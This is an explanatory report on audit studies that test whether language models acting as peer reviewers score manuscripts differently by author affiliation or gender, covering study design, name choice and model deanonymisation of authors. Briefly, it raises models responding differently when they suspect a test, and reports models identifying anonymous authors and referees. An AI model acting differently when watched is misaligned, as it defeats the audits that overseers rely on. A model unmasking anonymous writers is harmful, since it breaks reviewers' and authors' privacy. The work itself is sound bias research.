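# Audit studies of affiliation and gender bias in AI reviews of research

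## Correspondence studies and AI reviewers

A correspondence study is an experiment that measures discrimination by sending out fictitious written applications, matched except for one signalled attribute such as race or sex, and comparing the responses. Economists have used the design mostly to study employers. Researchers have recently applied it to language models (programs that produce text in response to a written request) that act as AI reviewers by scoring research manuscripts, commenting on them or recommending a decision. They give the AI reviewer otherwise identical manuscripts that signal different author affiliations or genders, and test whether the scores differ.

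### The hiring experiments

Surveys alone cannot settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see far more of an applicant than any survey records, and two workers who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to the person hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem by sending employers résumés from fictitious applicants, which let them control what employers saw.

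The researchers took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers with ones from another city, so that a Boston job seeker's résumé became a template for Chicago. They sorted the templates into a better and a worse pool, then widened the difference by adding details such as a certificate or a foreign language to the better ones. Most advertisements got four résumés, two from each pool. The researchers randomly assigned distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, to one résumé from each pool, and distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, to the other two. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés to more than 1,300 advertisers in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They counted a callback whenever an employer phoned or emailed to offer an interview.

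Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with White names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.50. In the same data, an extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 points, so having a White name had about the same effect as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for White names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

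The older way of running such a test was the in-person audit, in which matched pairs of people apply for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan preferred résumés for several reasons. Researchers can match two people's height, dialect and dress and coach their interview manner, but the two will never be alike in everything an employer might notice. The auditors also know what the study is about, and one who expects discrimination can unintentionally interview in a way that produces it. Auditors are expensive, so researchers could afford only a few pairs, and a single badly matched pair could drive the whole result. With résumés, there is no interview manner to control, and extra copies cost little.

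Written applications have some drawbacks compared with in-person audits. A callback is a cruder outcome than a job offer or a wage, and some employers may not have noticed the name or inferred race from it. Written applications also don't resolve an earlier objection from the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, that two groups with the same average quality may still differ in how widely that quality varies.

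Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), scaled the design up to find out which firms discriminate. They chose 108 large US companies and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county, with four pairs of applications per job. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely among firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating while holding the expected share of false positives to 5 percent.

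Their results for sex are perhaps more useful for auditing a language model. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation across firms of 2.7 points. There can be a good deal of discrimination in both directions even when the average gap is zero.

The size of the gap also seems to depend on the kind of judgement involved. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analysed 36,880 applications they had sent to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, callbacks for Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men were 18 to 28 percent below those for otherwise identical White men. The gaps were smaller in jobs where employers could rely on tests, certificates and other checkable criteria. Refereeing a paper requires a lot of judgement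 that can't be checked in this way, which is some reason to look for gaps there. Whether language models follow the same pattern would have to be tested separately.

### Three conditions for the inference

The cue is the text that signals the attribute under test. The gap is the difference in response to the same application under two cues, *Y*(a) − *Y*(b), where *Y*(a) is the response under cue a and *Y*(b) is the response under cue b. A researcher can read a gap as the effect of race, gender or affiliation only if three conditions hold.

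**The applications are otherwise identical.** Bertrand and Mullainathan met this condition only on average. They sent each employer different résumés, because two copies of the same résumé under different names would have revealed the experiment. Each employer's response to a résumé therefore gave either *Y*(a) or *Y*(b), never both. Random assignment balances the other differences between résumés over the whole sample, so the researcher can estimate the average gap but not the gap for a particular résumé.

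Correspondence studies assume that the cue conveys only the intended attribute, but a first name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of the mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship. They also chose not to signal race through membership of a minority organisation, because membership might convey more than race. Kline and colleagues tested whether the choice of name mattered within a given race and sex, and could not reject the hypothesis that it made no difference. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the names were interchangeable. An affiliation is a harder case, because a university's name carries information about money, colleagues and past output.

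**The evaluator does not know about the test.** An employer who suspects an experiment may behave better than usual or discard the applications. Kline and colleagues left one to two days between successive pairs of applications and made sure that no two applicants to the same firm shared a name, email address or phone number. The concern is different for a language model, because its training data include a lot of writing about bias and a request can look like a test.

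### What an AI reviewer takes in and puts out

An AI reviewer receives a prompt containing the manuscript and instructions for reviewing it, and may return a number, a decision, a written report or all of these. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an audit adapted from the résumé studies. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assess ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Each trial used five separate prompts. Two cast the model as an editor and asked for a quality score from 1 to 100 and a yes-or-no decision on rejecting the paper without sending it to referees. The other three cast it as a specialist reviewer and asked for a second score, written comments and a recommendation on rejection. The reviewer prompts also included abstracts of recent papers in the field. Across trials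 of the same paper, only the author's name and affiliation changed.

An audit that records only "accept" or "reject" can miss bias, because some models accept almost every paper. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, following the conference's reviewer guidelines and scoring nine criteria from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly every paper. The newer o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. If a model accepts a paper under both names, the measured gap is zero, even if the name changed the model's assessment. Bertrand and Mullainathan faced a milder version of this problem, since 83 percent of their advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Scores on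 a long scale can show smaller differences.

The rules of the journal or conference determine whether a reviewer sees a cue. Under single-blind review, the referee sees who wrote the paper, but the author does not learn who the referee is. Under double-blind review, neither learns the other's identity. The *Editorial Policy* of AEJ: Applied Economics specifies single-blind review, while large AI conferences commonly use double-blind review. Audits imitate double-blind review with a blind condition, in which the manuscript has no author name or affiliation. Researchers compare a named version with the blind one to learn whether showing an identity changes the response. They compare two named versions to learn which identity does better, which is closer to the design of a résumé study.

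### AI reviews in use

The largest deployment of AI reviewers so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference, which reviewed papers from August to November 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system read each paper as a PDF and examined its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, using a code interpreter and web search in some. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. The conference was double-blind, and the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Of the committee members who answered a voluntary survey, 13.8 percent said the AI review had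 changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

A year earlier, another AI conference, ICLR 2025, used a language model to help improve human reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the reviews to receive suggestions from a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, which flagged vague criticism, apparent misreadings and unprofessional remarks. The system posted feedback on 18,946 reviews in October and November 2024. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of these, compared with 9.4 percent of reviews in the control group.

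Economics journals followed in 2026. On August 14 Rousseau (2026) told members of the American Economic Association in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that its journals would use Refine, a commercial AI tool, to look for technical mistakes in papers that had received, or were close to receiving, an invitation to revise and resubmit. The association ruled out using it to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026), on Marginal Revolution, quotes Refine's announcement that the Econometric Society also uses the tool. In October Google DeepMind and the publisher Springer Nature said they were developing their own peer review tool, according to Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026).

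The organisers at AAAI, ICLR and the American Economic Association's journals have so far not let AI score or reject papers, so an audit that asks a model to do either doesn't test how they use AI. But Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. AEJ: Applied Economics allows referees to use AI if they disclose it and the tool's provider guarantees not to train models on the manuscript. The journal is single-blind, so referees know who wrote the paper, and neither condition stops them from including the author's name in the prompt.

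The case for wider use has also grown stronger. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, a much later and larger model than GPT-4o-mini, with 134 reviews that paid experts had written of 124 draft papers. The judges were GPT-5.5, a model from another company, and, for a sample of the pairs, former journal editors. The AI reviews did better on every measure, with about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the result a limited demonstration and holds that deciding what to publish still takes an accountable editor. Every manuscript was anonymous, so a model that reviewed these papers well could still mark the same paper differently once a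 name appears on it.

### From employers to models

The parts of the two designs correspond as follows.

| Hiring study | Audit of an AI reviewer |
|---|---|
| Employer | Language model |
| Résumé | Manuscript |
| Applicant's name | Author's name or affiliation line |
| Callback | Score or recommendation |
| One response to each résumé | Many responses to each manuscript |

The last row describes the main gain. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice. A language model that receives each request separately has no memory of earlier ones if no history is stored, so a researcher can submit the same manuscript under every cue and as often as the budget allows. Howell and colleagues crossed 40 author names with four universities and ten manuscripts, and ran each combination 50 times. This gave them 80,000 named responses for each of their five prompts and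 let them observe both *Y*(a) and *Y*(b) for the same paper. They needed the repeated runs because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary, and averaging over the runs separates that noise from the effect of the name.

Querying one model repeatedly does not add variety in reviewers or papers. Bertrand and Mullainathan heard from many employers, and Kline and colleagues heard from 108 firms that behaved very differently from one another. Eighty thousand responses from GPT-4o-mini show only how that model reviewed ten papers.

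## Choosing the names and affiliations

Audits of AI reviewers usually vary one line near the top of the manuscript, which gives an author's name and university. The auditor wants this line to signal a single attribute, such as gender, but a reader can also infer other things from it, such as the author's likely race, age, class and country, and how well funded the work was. Any of these could explain a gap in scores, so the choice of names and universities limits what an audit can show.

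### What a name signals

Researchers have often chosen names without checking how people perceive them. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, counted 89 correspondence studies since 1970 that used names to signal race. More than a third took their names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment or from one other popular list, and fewer than one in five tested the names on anyone first.

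In 2014 and 2015 Gaddis tested 200 first names on 7,881 Americans. Each respondent saw 20 names, with or without surnames, and wrote down the race or ethnicity they associated with each. He picked the names from New York birth records, which give the mother's race and education, so he could compare names that were alike in race but not in class. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92 percent of the mothers were Black, but only 13 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57 percent of those who chose Jabari.

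Respondents recognised the Black names popular with the least educated mothers as Black 92 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those popular with the most educated mothers. An auditor therefore has to choose between names that signal race clearly but also suggest a less educated family, and names that avoid that suggestion but often fail to signal race. This overlap between race and education does not necessarily distort the results. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that it did among employers, but a language model may behave differently.

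Surnames also affect how clearly a name signals race. In Gaddis's survey, respondents recognized Black first names as Black more often when paired with a surname common among Black Americans (82.5 percent) than with no surname (75.0) or a typically White one (66.5). Crabtree and Chykina (2018), in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, add that what a surname reveals about race depends on who lives in the surrounding area. On a manuscript, the university indicates the area, so the same surname may signal race differently at two universities.

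Names also signal age. Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most did so strongly, but that people's guesses poorly matched the true average birth year. An auditor therefore can't use birth records to work out how old a name sounds. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine language models review 252 machine learning papers under different author lines. They took their names from lists of the most common ones in each country, and their American authors were Liam Smith and Olivia Johnson. Liam and Olivia have recently topped the rankings for American newborns, so an auditor would have to test whether these names make a model picture a younger author.

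Larger name lists make it easier to control for such things. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names, and ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. The characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics* provides similar ratings for 2,000 German first names, including perceived sex, foreign origin, familiarity and age. Researchers who pair names by sound still need such ratings, because people may not perceive a pair like Alexander and Alexandria alike, as Morsch (2026) warns in *What's in a Name?*

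It makes sense to match male and female names on age, class, race and familiarity, but not on perceived competence. Most of the German names that participants rated highest for intelligence and competence were male. If people think a woman is less competent because she is a woman, an auditor who picks male and female names with equal competence ratings removes part of the bias the audit is meant to measure.

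Foreignness is harder to separate from ethnicity. Howell and colleagues used Asian American names such as Vivian Cheng and George Yang alongside Chinese and Indian names such as Liu Xiaohong and Rahul Sharma, then combined them into a single "Asian" group because the outcomes varied little. The Chinese and Indian names also suggest that the author is from abroad, and the combined estimate averages over both sets of names. Many readers also get little idea of gender from Chinese names in Roman letters, which would weaken any gender comparison that relies on them.

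One name per group is too few, because the auditor can't tell the effect of the group from a quirk of the name, as Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They used two names per group for one set of medical cases and ten for another. Howell and colleagues used four for each gender in most groups, but a quirk of one name could still affect the results. For example, one of their four names for Black men is Jermaine Jackson, which is also the name of a famous singer.

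### Whether the model reads the cue as intended

Human ratings are a starting point, but the reviewer in these audits is a model. Howell and colleagues offer some evidence that models can infer attributes from the names in their study. When asked to write CVs for the same invented authors, GPT-4.1-nano gave tenure to 54.6 percent of the men and 31.1 percent of the women. But a different model, GPT-4o-mini, did the reviewing, and differences between CVs don't reveal which attribute GPT-4.1-nano inferred from a given name.

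A more direct check is to question the model under audit. The auditor sends each name on its own, in a request separate from any review, and asks what gender, race, age and nationality the model associates with it. The model should be allowed to answer "none", as respondents were in Gaddis's survey. The auditor repeats the request, calculates the share of answers that match the intended signal, and can drop names below some cut-off, say 90 percent. The auditor should do this before looking at any review scores, so that the results can't influence the choice of names. In the same requests, the auditor can also ask whether the name belongs to anyone well known. The auditor should then repeat the check with the university attached, because it may change what the model associates with the name.

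It also helps to check that the model detects the author's name and affiliation, which are a few words in a manuscript of perhaps ten thousand. The auditor can send the complete review prompt and ask only for these details. If the model gets them wrong, a gap of zero in the audit may just mean that it missed them. Correct answers make a gap of zero more informative, although the model may still read the name differently when its task is to review.

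Stating the attribute outright would remove any doubt about whether the model understood it. Young and Matthews ran their medical cases both ways, describing the patient as, for example, a Black woman in one version and giving only a name in the other. But developers train models to be careful about race and gender, so an explicit label may prompt a more guarded answer than a name would. Young and Matthews also describe a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on which cue stood for a group. A gap between male and female names is therefore evidence about those particular names, and about male and female authors in general only to the extent that other cues show the same gap.

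### Choosing the universities

A university's name conveys even more information than a person's name. Four audits handled this in different ways, so their results measure different things.

Howell and colleagues paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away. Each pair is in one state, so neither country nor region can explain a gap between the two universities. Howell and colleagues describe the contrast as isolating prestige. It does separate prestige from geography, but Harvard and Stanford are also private, rich and heavily engaged in research, while the other two are public and do much less research. Perhaps prestige can't be separated from these differences, since they are much of what makes a university prestigious. The pairs are also extreme, so a model that distinguishes Harvard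 from Bridgewater State might treat Harvard and an ordinary state research university alike.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used more universities but did not hold country constant. Their eight stronger institutions are in the United States, Switzerland, Germany, China and Britain. The eight weaker ones include the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, the University of Lagos in Nigeria, Midlands State University in Zimbabwe and Dong A University in Vietnam. The researchers also changed the author's name to suit the country. Changing a paper's affiliation from MIT to Midlands State therefore changes the university's rank, the country, its wealth and the author's apparent ethnicity at once.

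The reviews suggest that wealth, at least, affected how some models interpreted the affiliation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, listed the Lagos affiliation as a minor concern because of "potential resource constraints". That concern could apply to a university of any rank in a poor country.

The set does contain some cleaner comparisons. Both groups include American, German and Chinese institutions, so MIT can be compared with Texas A&M University–Kingsville, the Technical University of Munich with Rostock, and Tsinghua with Henan. Of the 64 possible pairings of a stronger with a weaker institution, 8 are within one country, and a reanalysis could use only those. Even then, Savannah State, one of the two weaker American institutions, may signal race as well as rank because it is a historically Black university.

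Macharla Vasu and colleagues also say that the models' consistent preference for the stronger group of institutions supports how they sorted the institutions. This reasoning is circular if the sorting is then used to show that models prefer strong institutions. The published rankings they consulted are a better justification because they don't depend on the audit's results.

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) audited four models on economics papers, but its choice of institutions makes it impossible to separate the effect of rank from that of country. The three elite institutions were MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics. The three less recognised ones were in South Africa, Singapore and Thailand, so none shared a country with an elite university.

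In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) assigned papers either to highly ranked institutions or to fictitious ones whose names resembled those of small institutions. An invented university has no known shortage of equipment, and no country's reputation attached to it unless its name suggests one, but the model's training data also contains nothing about it. Alharbi acknowledges that this tests unfamiliarity together with a modest name, and not membership of an established low-prestige institution. His finding that affiliation made no difference therefore leaves open how the same two models would treat Bridgewater State. An audit could separate unfamiliarity from low prestige by comparing an invented college with a real one that the model recognises as low-ranked.

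### Famous authors

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested gender and academic reputation together by attributing papers to the top five men and top five women in RePEc, a database that ranks economists, and to five male and five female names generated at random.

The comparison between the famous men and the famous women mixes gender with other differences. Men dominate the top of the economics rankings, so the five leading women will generally rank below the five leading men. The two groups also differ in the subjects they work on and in how much other people have written about them. A model that rewards fame and ignores gender could therefore still score the men higher. The random names are a better test of gender bias. Three of the models penalized women among the famous economists, but this penalty did not appear with the random names.

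As the researchers point out, a leading economist's name differs from a random one both in being famous and in belonging to an economist. Comparing only these two groups therefore can't show whether a model favours famous economists or anyone it recognises as an economist. To tell which, an audit needs a third group of real but little-known economists, which an earlier version of the study included.

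### When the cue doesn't fit the paper

The same manuscript may be more believable under one author line than another. The papers in Howell and colleagues' audit included work in microbiology, neuroscience and medicine. They note that all four of their universities teach across these fields, but a university can teach biology without having a laboratory that could run an expensive experiment. If a model gives such a paper a lower score when it comes from a teaching college, the reason may be that the author seems less likely to have been able to do the work. That is still an effect of affiliation, but it differs from a general preference for Harvard and should be weaker for a paper that needs only a laptop and public data.

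An auditor can test for this by sorting the manuscripts by the resources the research required, before running any reviews. If the affiliation gap is much larger for expensive experiments than for cheap ones in the same field, the plausibility of the work being done at the named university probably explains part of the gap. A simpler option is to use only papers that someone at any of the universities could have written, though the results would then apply to a narrower range of research.

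A name can also seem out of place at a university or in a field. For their gender test, Macharla Vasu and colleagues placed authors such as David Brown and Mary Smith at both MIT and Gondar. Using the same names in both places is good practice because it keeps ethnicity from changing with the university. But an author called Mary Smith is more surprising in Ethiopia than at MIT, and a model might take her for a visitor. Pataranutaporn and colleagues drew three papers from each of 110 journals and submitted every paper under every name in their study, so articles from the *Journal of Wine Economics* appeared under the names of some of the world's most cited economists.

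The most common mismatch is the number of authors. Howell and colleagues presented every manuscript as the work of one person, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues put exactly one author and affiliation on each. Teams produce much of modern science, so a large laboratory study with a single author looks odd. If it looks equally odd under every name, the oddness doesn't affect a comparison between two named versions. But it may look odder under some names, because a lone author at a small college seems less likely to have run a large study than a lone author at Stanford. Even equal oddness would affect a comparison between a named version and the blind one. The blind version leaves open how many people wrote the paper, so adding a name reveals an identity and also turns a possible team into one person.

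A single invented author also can't represent a team, which may include men and women, or a first author in Lagos and a last author in Cambridge. In many laboratory sciences the first author did most of the work and the last one runs the group, while economists usually list names alphabetically. Howell and colleagues suggest varying the size and make-up of the team to test whether models give more weight to the first or the last author. An auditor could replace each author with an invented one and change the gender or affiliation at a single position. This would measure the effect of that change in that team, which is narrower than the effect of "a female author" but closer to what a reviewer sees.

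### A crossed set of cues

Researchers can separate attributes that usually occur together by crossing them, so that each value of one appears with each value of the others. An example is a design with two countries, two levels of institutional rank and two genders. Four of the institutions on Macharla Vasu and colleagues' list are enough to cover the first two attributes. The figures below are invented scores out of 100 for one set of manuscripts, averaged over all the names.

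| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rank | MIT: 70 | Technical University of Munich: 68 |
| Lower rank | Texas A&M–Kingsville: 66 | Rostock: 65 |

The auditor could use Sarah Meyer, Daniel Meyer, Charlotte Becker and Paul Becker as author names. Gaddis's survey included all four first names and both surnames as signals that a person is White, and the names are plausible in either country, so the auditor can use the same ones with every university. Each woman shares a surname with a man. The auditor would still have to check that the model associates the names with similar ages and with no one famous. Each manuscript has 16 named versions, one for each combination of the four names and four universities, and one blind version.

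| Comparison | What stays the same | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIT with Kingsville, Munich with Rostock | Country and names | Rank within each country: 4 and 3 points |
| MIT with Munich, Kingsville with Rostock | Approximate rank and names | Country at each rank: 2 points and 1 point |
| Sarah with Daniel Meyer, Charlotte with Paul Becker | University and surname | Gender |
| Gender gap at the lower-ranked universities with the gap at the higher-ranked ones | Countries and names | Whether gender matters more at one rank |
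| MIT with Rostock | Names | Rank and country together: 5 points |

The last row shows what goes wrong without crossing. The gap between MIT and Rostock is the country gap at the higher rank plus the rank gap within Germany:

(70 − 68) + (68 − 65) = 5.

Researchers who compared only MIT and Rostock would see the total difference of 5 but could not divide it. If they called all of it a prestige effect, they would overstate the effect of rank within Germany by two-thirds.

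Howell and colleagues crossed gender with institutional rank, so they could test whether a woman's name affects the score differently at Bridgewater State than at Harvard. Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied names and affiliations in separate versions of each paper, so they could estimate an effect for each but not whether one depends on the other.

The design separates the effects of only those attributes that the auditor varies. Kingsville's students, unlike Rostock's, are mostly Hispanic. With only one university for each combination of rank and country, such differences affect the measured rank and country gaps. Using several universities for each combination would reduce this problem, for the same reason that using several names per group does. The comparison between countries also assumes that Kingsville ranks about as far below MIT as Rostock does below Munich.

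No Ethiopian or Zimbabwean university ranks alongside MIT, so an auditor can't use real institutions to test every combination of rank and national wealth. The auditor can still compare lower-ranked universities, such as Gondar in Ethiopia and Kingsville in the United States. The difference in reviews between the two affiliations would measure the effect of the country and everything associated with it, including its wealth, with rank roughly constant.

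## Removing the real author from the manuscript

Audits of AI reviewers mostly put false names on real papers, because a convincing research paper is much harder to invent than a résumé. The model may therefore be able to identify the real author, a problem that hiring studies don't have.

Howell and colleagues ran into this problem with ten papers published in early 2025, after the cutoff date for GPT-4o-mini's training data. The model had no internet access, yet it correctly named the real authors for six of them. Preprints, working papers and press coverage had already put the titles and authors' names into its training data.

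Howell and colleagues then disguised the papers by removing the authors' names and anything that identified the journal, reformatting each manuscript to look like a working paper, and altering the titles and abstracts. When they repeated the test, GPT-4o-mini could no longer name the authors. That result holds only for GPT-4o-mini. A newer model may have been trained on the published articles and recognise them from the main text, so anyone who reuses these manuscripts would have to run the test again.

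### Where the clues are

A model may have memorized a paper's text, or an earlier draft, together with the authors' names. Even if it has not, other clues remain. Researchers tend to cite their own work, and *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2003 study by Hill and Provost that identified authors 40 to 45 percent of the time from citations alone. Acknowledgements name funders and colleagues. Links to code and data often contain a username or the name of a laboratory. Authors also have writing habits and return to the same problems and methods.

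An AI reviewer with web search may not need these clues, since a search for the title will often find a preprint with the names on it. Search also helps identify authors when no copy of the text is online. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave language models web search and pools of candidates to match anonymous users across platforms.

The software around a model can also reveal an author's identity. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quote the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written. Auditors who test a model on their own papers should therefore use a connection that carries no account details.

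### How well current models identify authors

Desai and colleagues tested current models on 120 computational linguistics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 19 and 22 October 2026. They removed the author line, bibliography, appendices and acknowledgements, and replaced links, email addresses and affiliations with placeholders, but kept the citations in the text. They asked each model who had written each paper, giving it no web access or list of candidates. They counted an answer as correct if it named any author.

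The table gives the percentage of papers for which each model did so. The last two columns cover papers that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled as human-written or AI-written. It labelled the other 56 as mixed.

| Model | All 120 papers | 34 human-written | 30 AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 46 | 85 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 73 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 32 | 65 | 7 |
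| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 35 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | 18 | 0 |

The models are unlikely to have memorized the papers, which appeared after Opus 5.5's release and Fable 5.2's training cutoff in June 2026. Fable 5.2 also named the writers of 55 percent of 15,136 referee reports from the machine learning conference ICML 2020, which had never made the reports or their authorship public. The models seem to have learned to identify people from their other writing.

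Part of a model's ability to identify authors comes from knowing who works on a topic. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of the 34 human-written papers and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher in the area. It named one of the paper's authors 12 percent of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53 percent of the time. When it had the full text and was asked who wrote the paper, it did so 76 percent of the time. Altering the title and abstract, as Howell and colleagues did, would therefore probably not hide the author from a current model.

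These rates come only from the field that builds language models, and economists or biologists may be harder to recognise. However, Fable 5.2 named the referee for 78 percent of 90 recent reports from *Nature* and its sister journals, which are mostly outside computer science and often use prominent referees.

Older and smaller models can also narrow down the author from a short list. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested two open models with 2023 training cutoffs on the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 and 2025, excluding those with earlier preprints. Each paper came with five candidates, one of them a real author. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first 42 percent of the time when the other four worked on similar topics, and 69 percent of the time when they came from unrelated fields.

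The model scored 42 percent, about twice the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Gloire and Mitra stress that 20 graduate researchers scored only 11 percent on the same task. That is below chance, so something other than the task's difficulty may have lowered the human result, and chance is the better baseline for the model.

Gloire and Mitra used lists because the models gave sparse and inconsistent answers when asked to name an author freely. This matters for Howell and colleagues' check because a model that can't name the author may still have a good idea of who it could be, or may guess that the work came from a rich American laboratory. An auditor should therefore ask the model to name the author, then ask it to pick the author from a list that includes four others from the same field, and also ask what kind of institution the paper came from.

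Whether a model names the author also depends on the route and reasoning setting the auditor uses. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 journal referee reports through two routes, with a short question about who wrote each one. It named the right person for 128 reports through Anthropic's API but for only 47 through Claude Code, largely because it refused more often there, and a model that refuses may still have recognised the author. More reasoning can also improve accuracy. On comments from Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 percent at the highest. The auditor should therefore use the same route and reasoning setting for the check as for the audit, and repeat the check several times.

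### What recognition does to the estimate

Suppose a model ignores the printed name whenever it recognises the real author. Let *g* be the gap on papers where it believes the printed name, and *r* the fraction of papers on which it does not. If the two sets of papers are otherwise alike, then

measured gap = (1 − *r*) × *g*.

If Howell and colleagues had left their papers undisguised, and GPT-4o-mini had ignored the printed name on all six it recognised, *r* would have been 0.6. A gap of 2 points would have appeared as 0.8 points. The auditor would have needed about six times as many observations to detect it, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

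The fraction *r* is probably smaller than the share of papers a model can identify. A model may name the author when asked, yet still rely on the printed name when reviewing. Dividing the measured gap by one minus the recognition rate would then overcorrect. Reporting the gap separately for recognised and unrecognised papers is safer. But recognised papers tend to have better-known authors, so a difference between the two groups could have causes other than recognition. Comparing the same papers before and after disguising them avoids that problem, as long as the disguise doesn't change how the model treats the names.

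Recognition could also make the gap larger. Many papers in a leading journal come from elite universities, so a false Harvard affiliation will often be closer to the truth than a false Bridgewater State one. If a model marks papers down when the author line looks wrong, it may penalize the Bridgewater State version more. A wrong name could also lead the model to respond as if it were being tested.

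Even in the blind condition, a model may recognise the author, and then its review is not blind. The table below illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A Harvard affiliation raises the score by 1 point, and a Bridgewater State affiliation lowers it by 1. The real authors are well known, and recognising them also raises the score by 1. The model recognises them on 60 percent of the papers.

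| | Harvard minus blind | Bridgewater State minus blind | Harvard minus Bridgewater State |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | +1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Model ignores the printed name when it recognises the author | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model believes the printed name, and uses the recognised author only when no name appears | +0.4 | −1.6 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the average blind score is 0.6 points too high. This makes the advantage of Harvard look smaller than it is and the penalty for Bridgewater State look larger. The comparison between the two named versions is unaffected because it doesn't use the blind score. An auditor who isn't sure the blind version is really blind should rely on comparisons between named versions.

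Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported their main results relative to the blind version. They chose articles from late 2024 and early 2025 so that the models would not be able to identify the authors. But they note that most economics papers now circulate as preprints, and publication in economics can take years. Many of their articles were probably online before the models' training cutoffs (December 2023 for Llama 3.3). If the models identified some of the authors, the blind scores would reflect that.

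### The remedies and what they cost

Using papers newer than the model's training cutoff is the easiest precaution, and it leaves the text intact. The model can't have been trained on the published article, but it may have been trained on earlier drafts, and it may still identify an author from their other work. The precaution also stops working for models with later cutoffs. Alharbi used papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference in September 2025, which were newer than the cutoffs of both models he tested but are older than Fable 5.2's.

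Recent papers can also differ from what the referees saw. Alharbi notes that the public file of an accepted ICLR paper is the final version, which the authors may have revised after review. He searched the Internet Archive for copies saved during the review period and found only 16. This mainly affects comparisons with human scores, but an audit of accepted papers may also be testing versions revised after review.

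Unpublished manuscripts avoid the memory problem if no draft has circulated. But the auditor has to find authors willing to share them, and those authors may not be typical. The auditor also needs a guarantee that the model's provider won't train on the manuscripts. Other researchers can't repeat the audit unless the authors agree to release their papers. Keeping a text private doesn't hide who wrote it, as the ICML reports show.

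Alharbi removed the author blocks, acknowledgements and reference lists, and cropped page headers that named the conference, but left citations in the main text, which may still contain the author's name. Desai and colleagues also left these citations in. In their experiment, Opus 5.5 identified 61 percent of the 18 papers that cited the authors' own work and 30 percent of the other 102.

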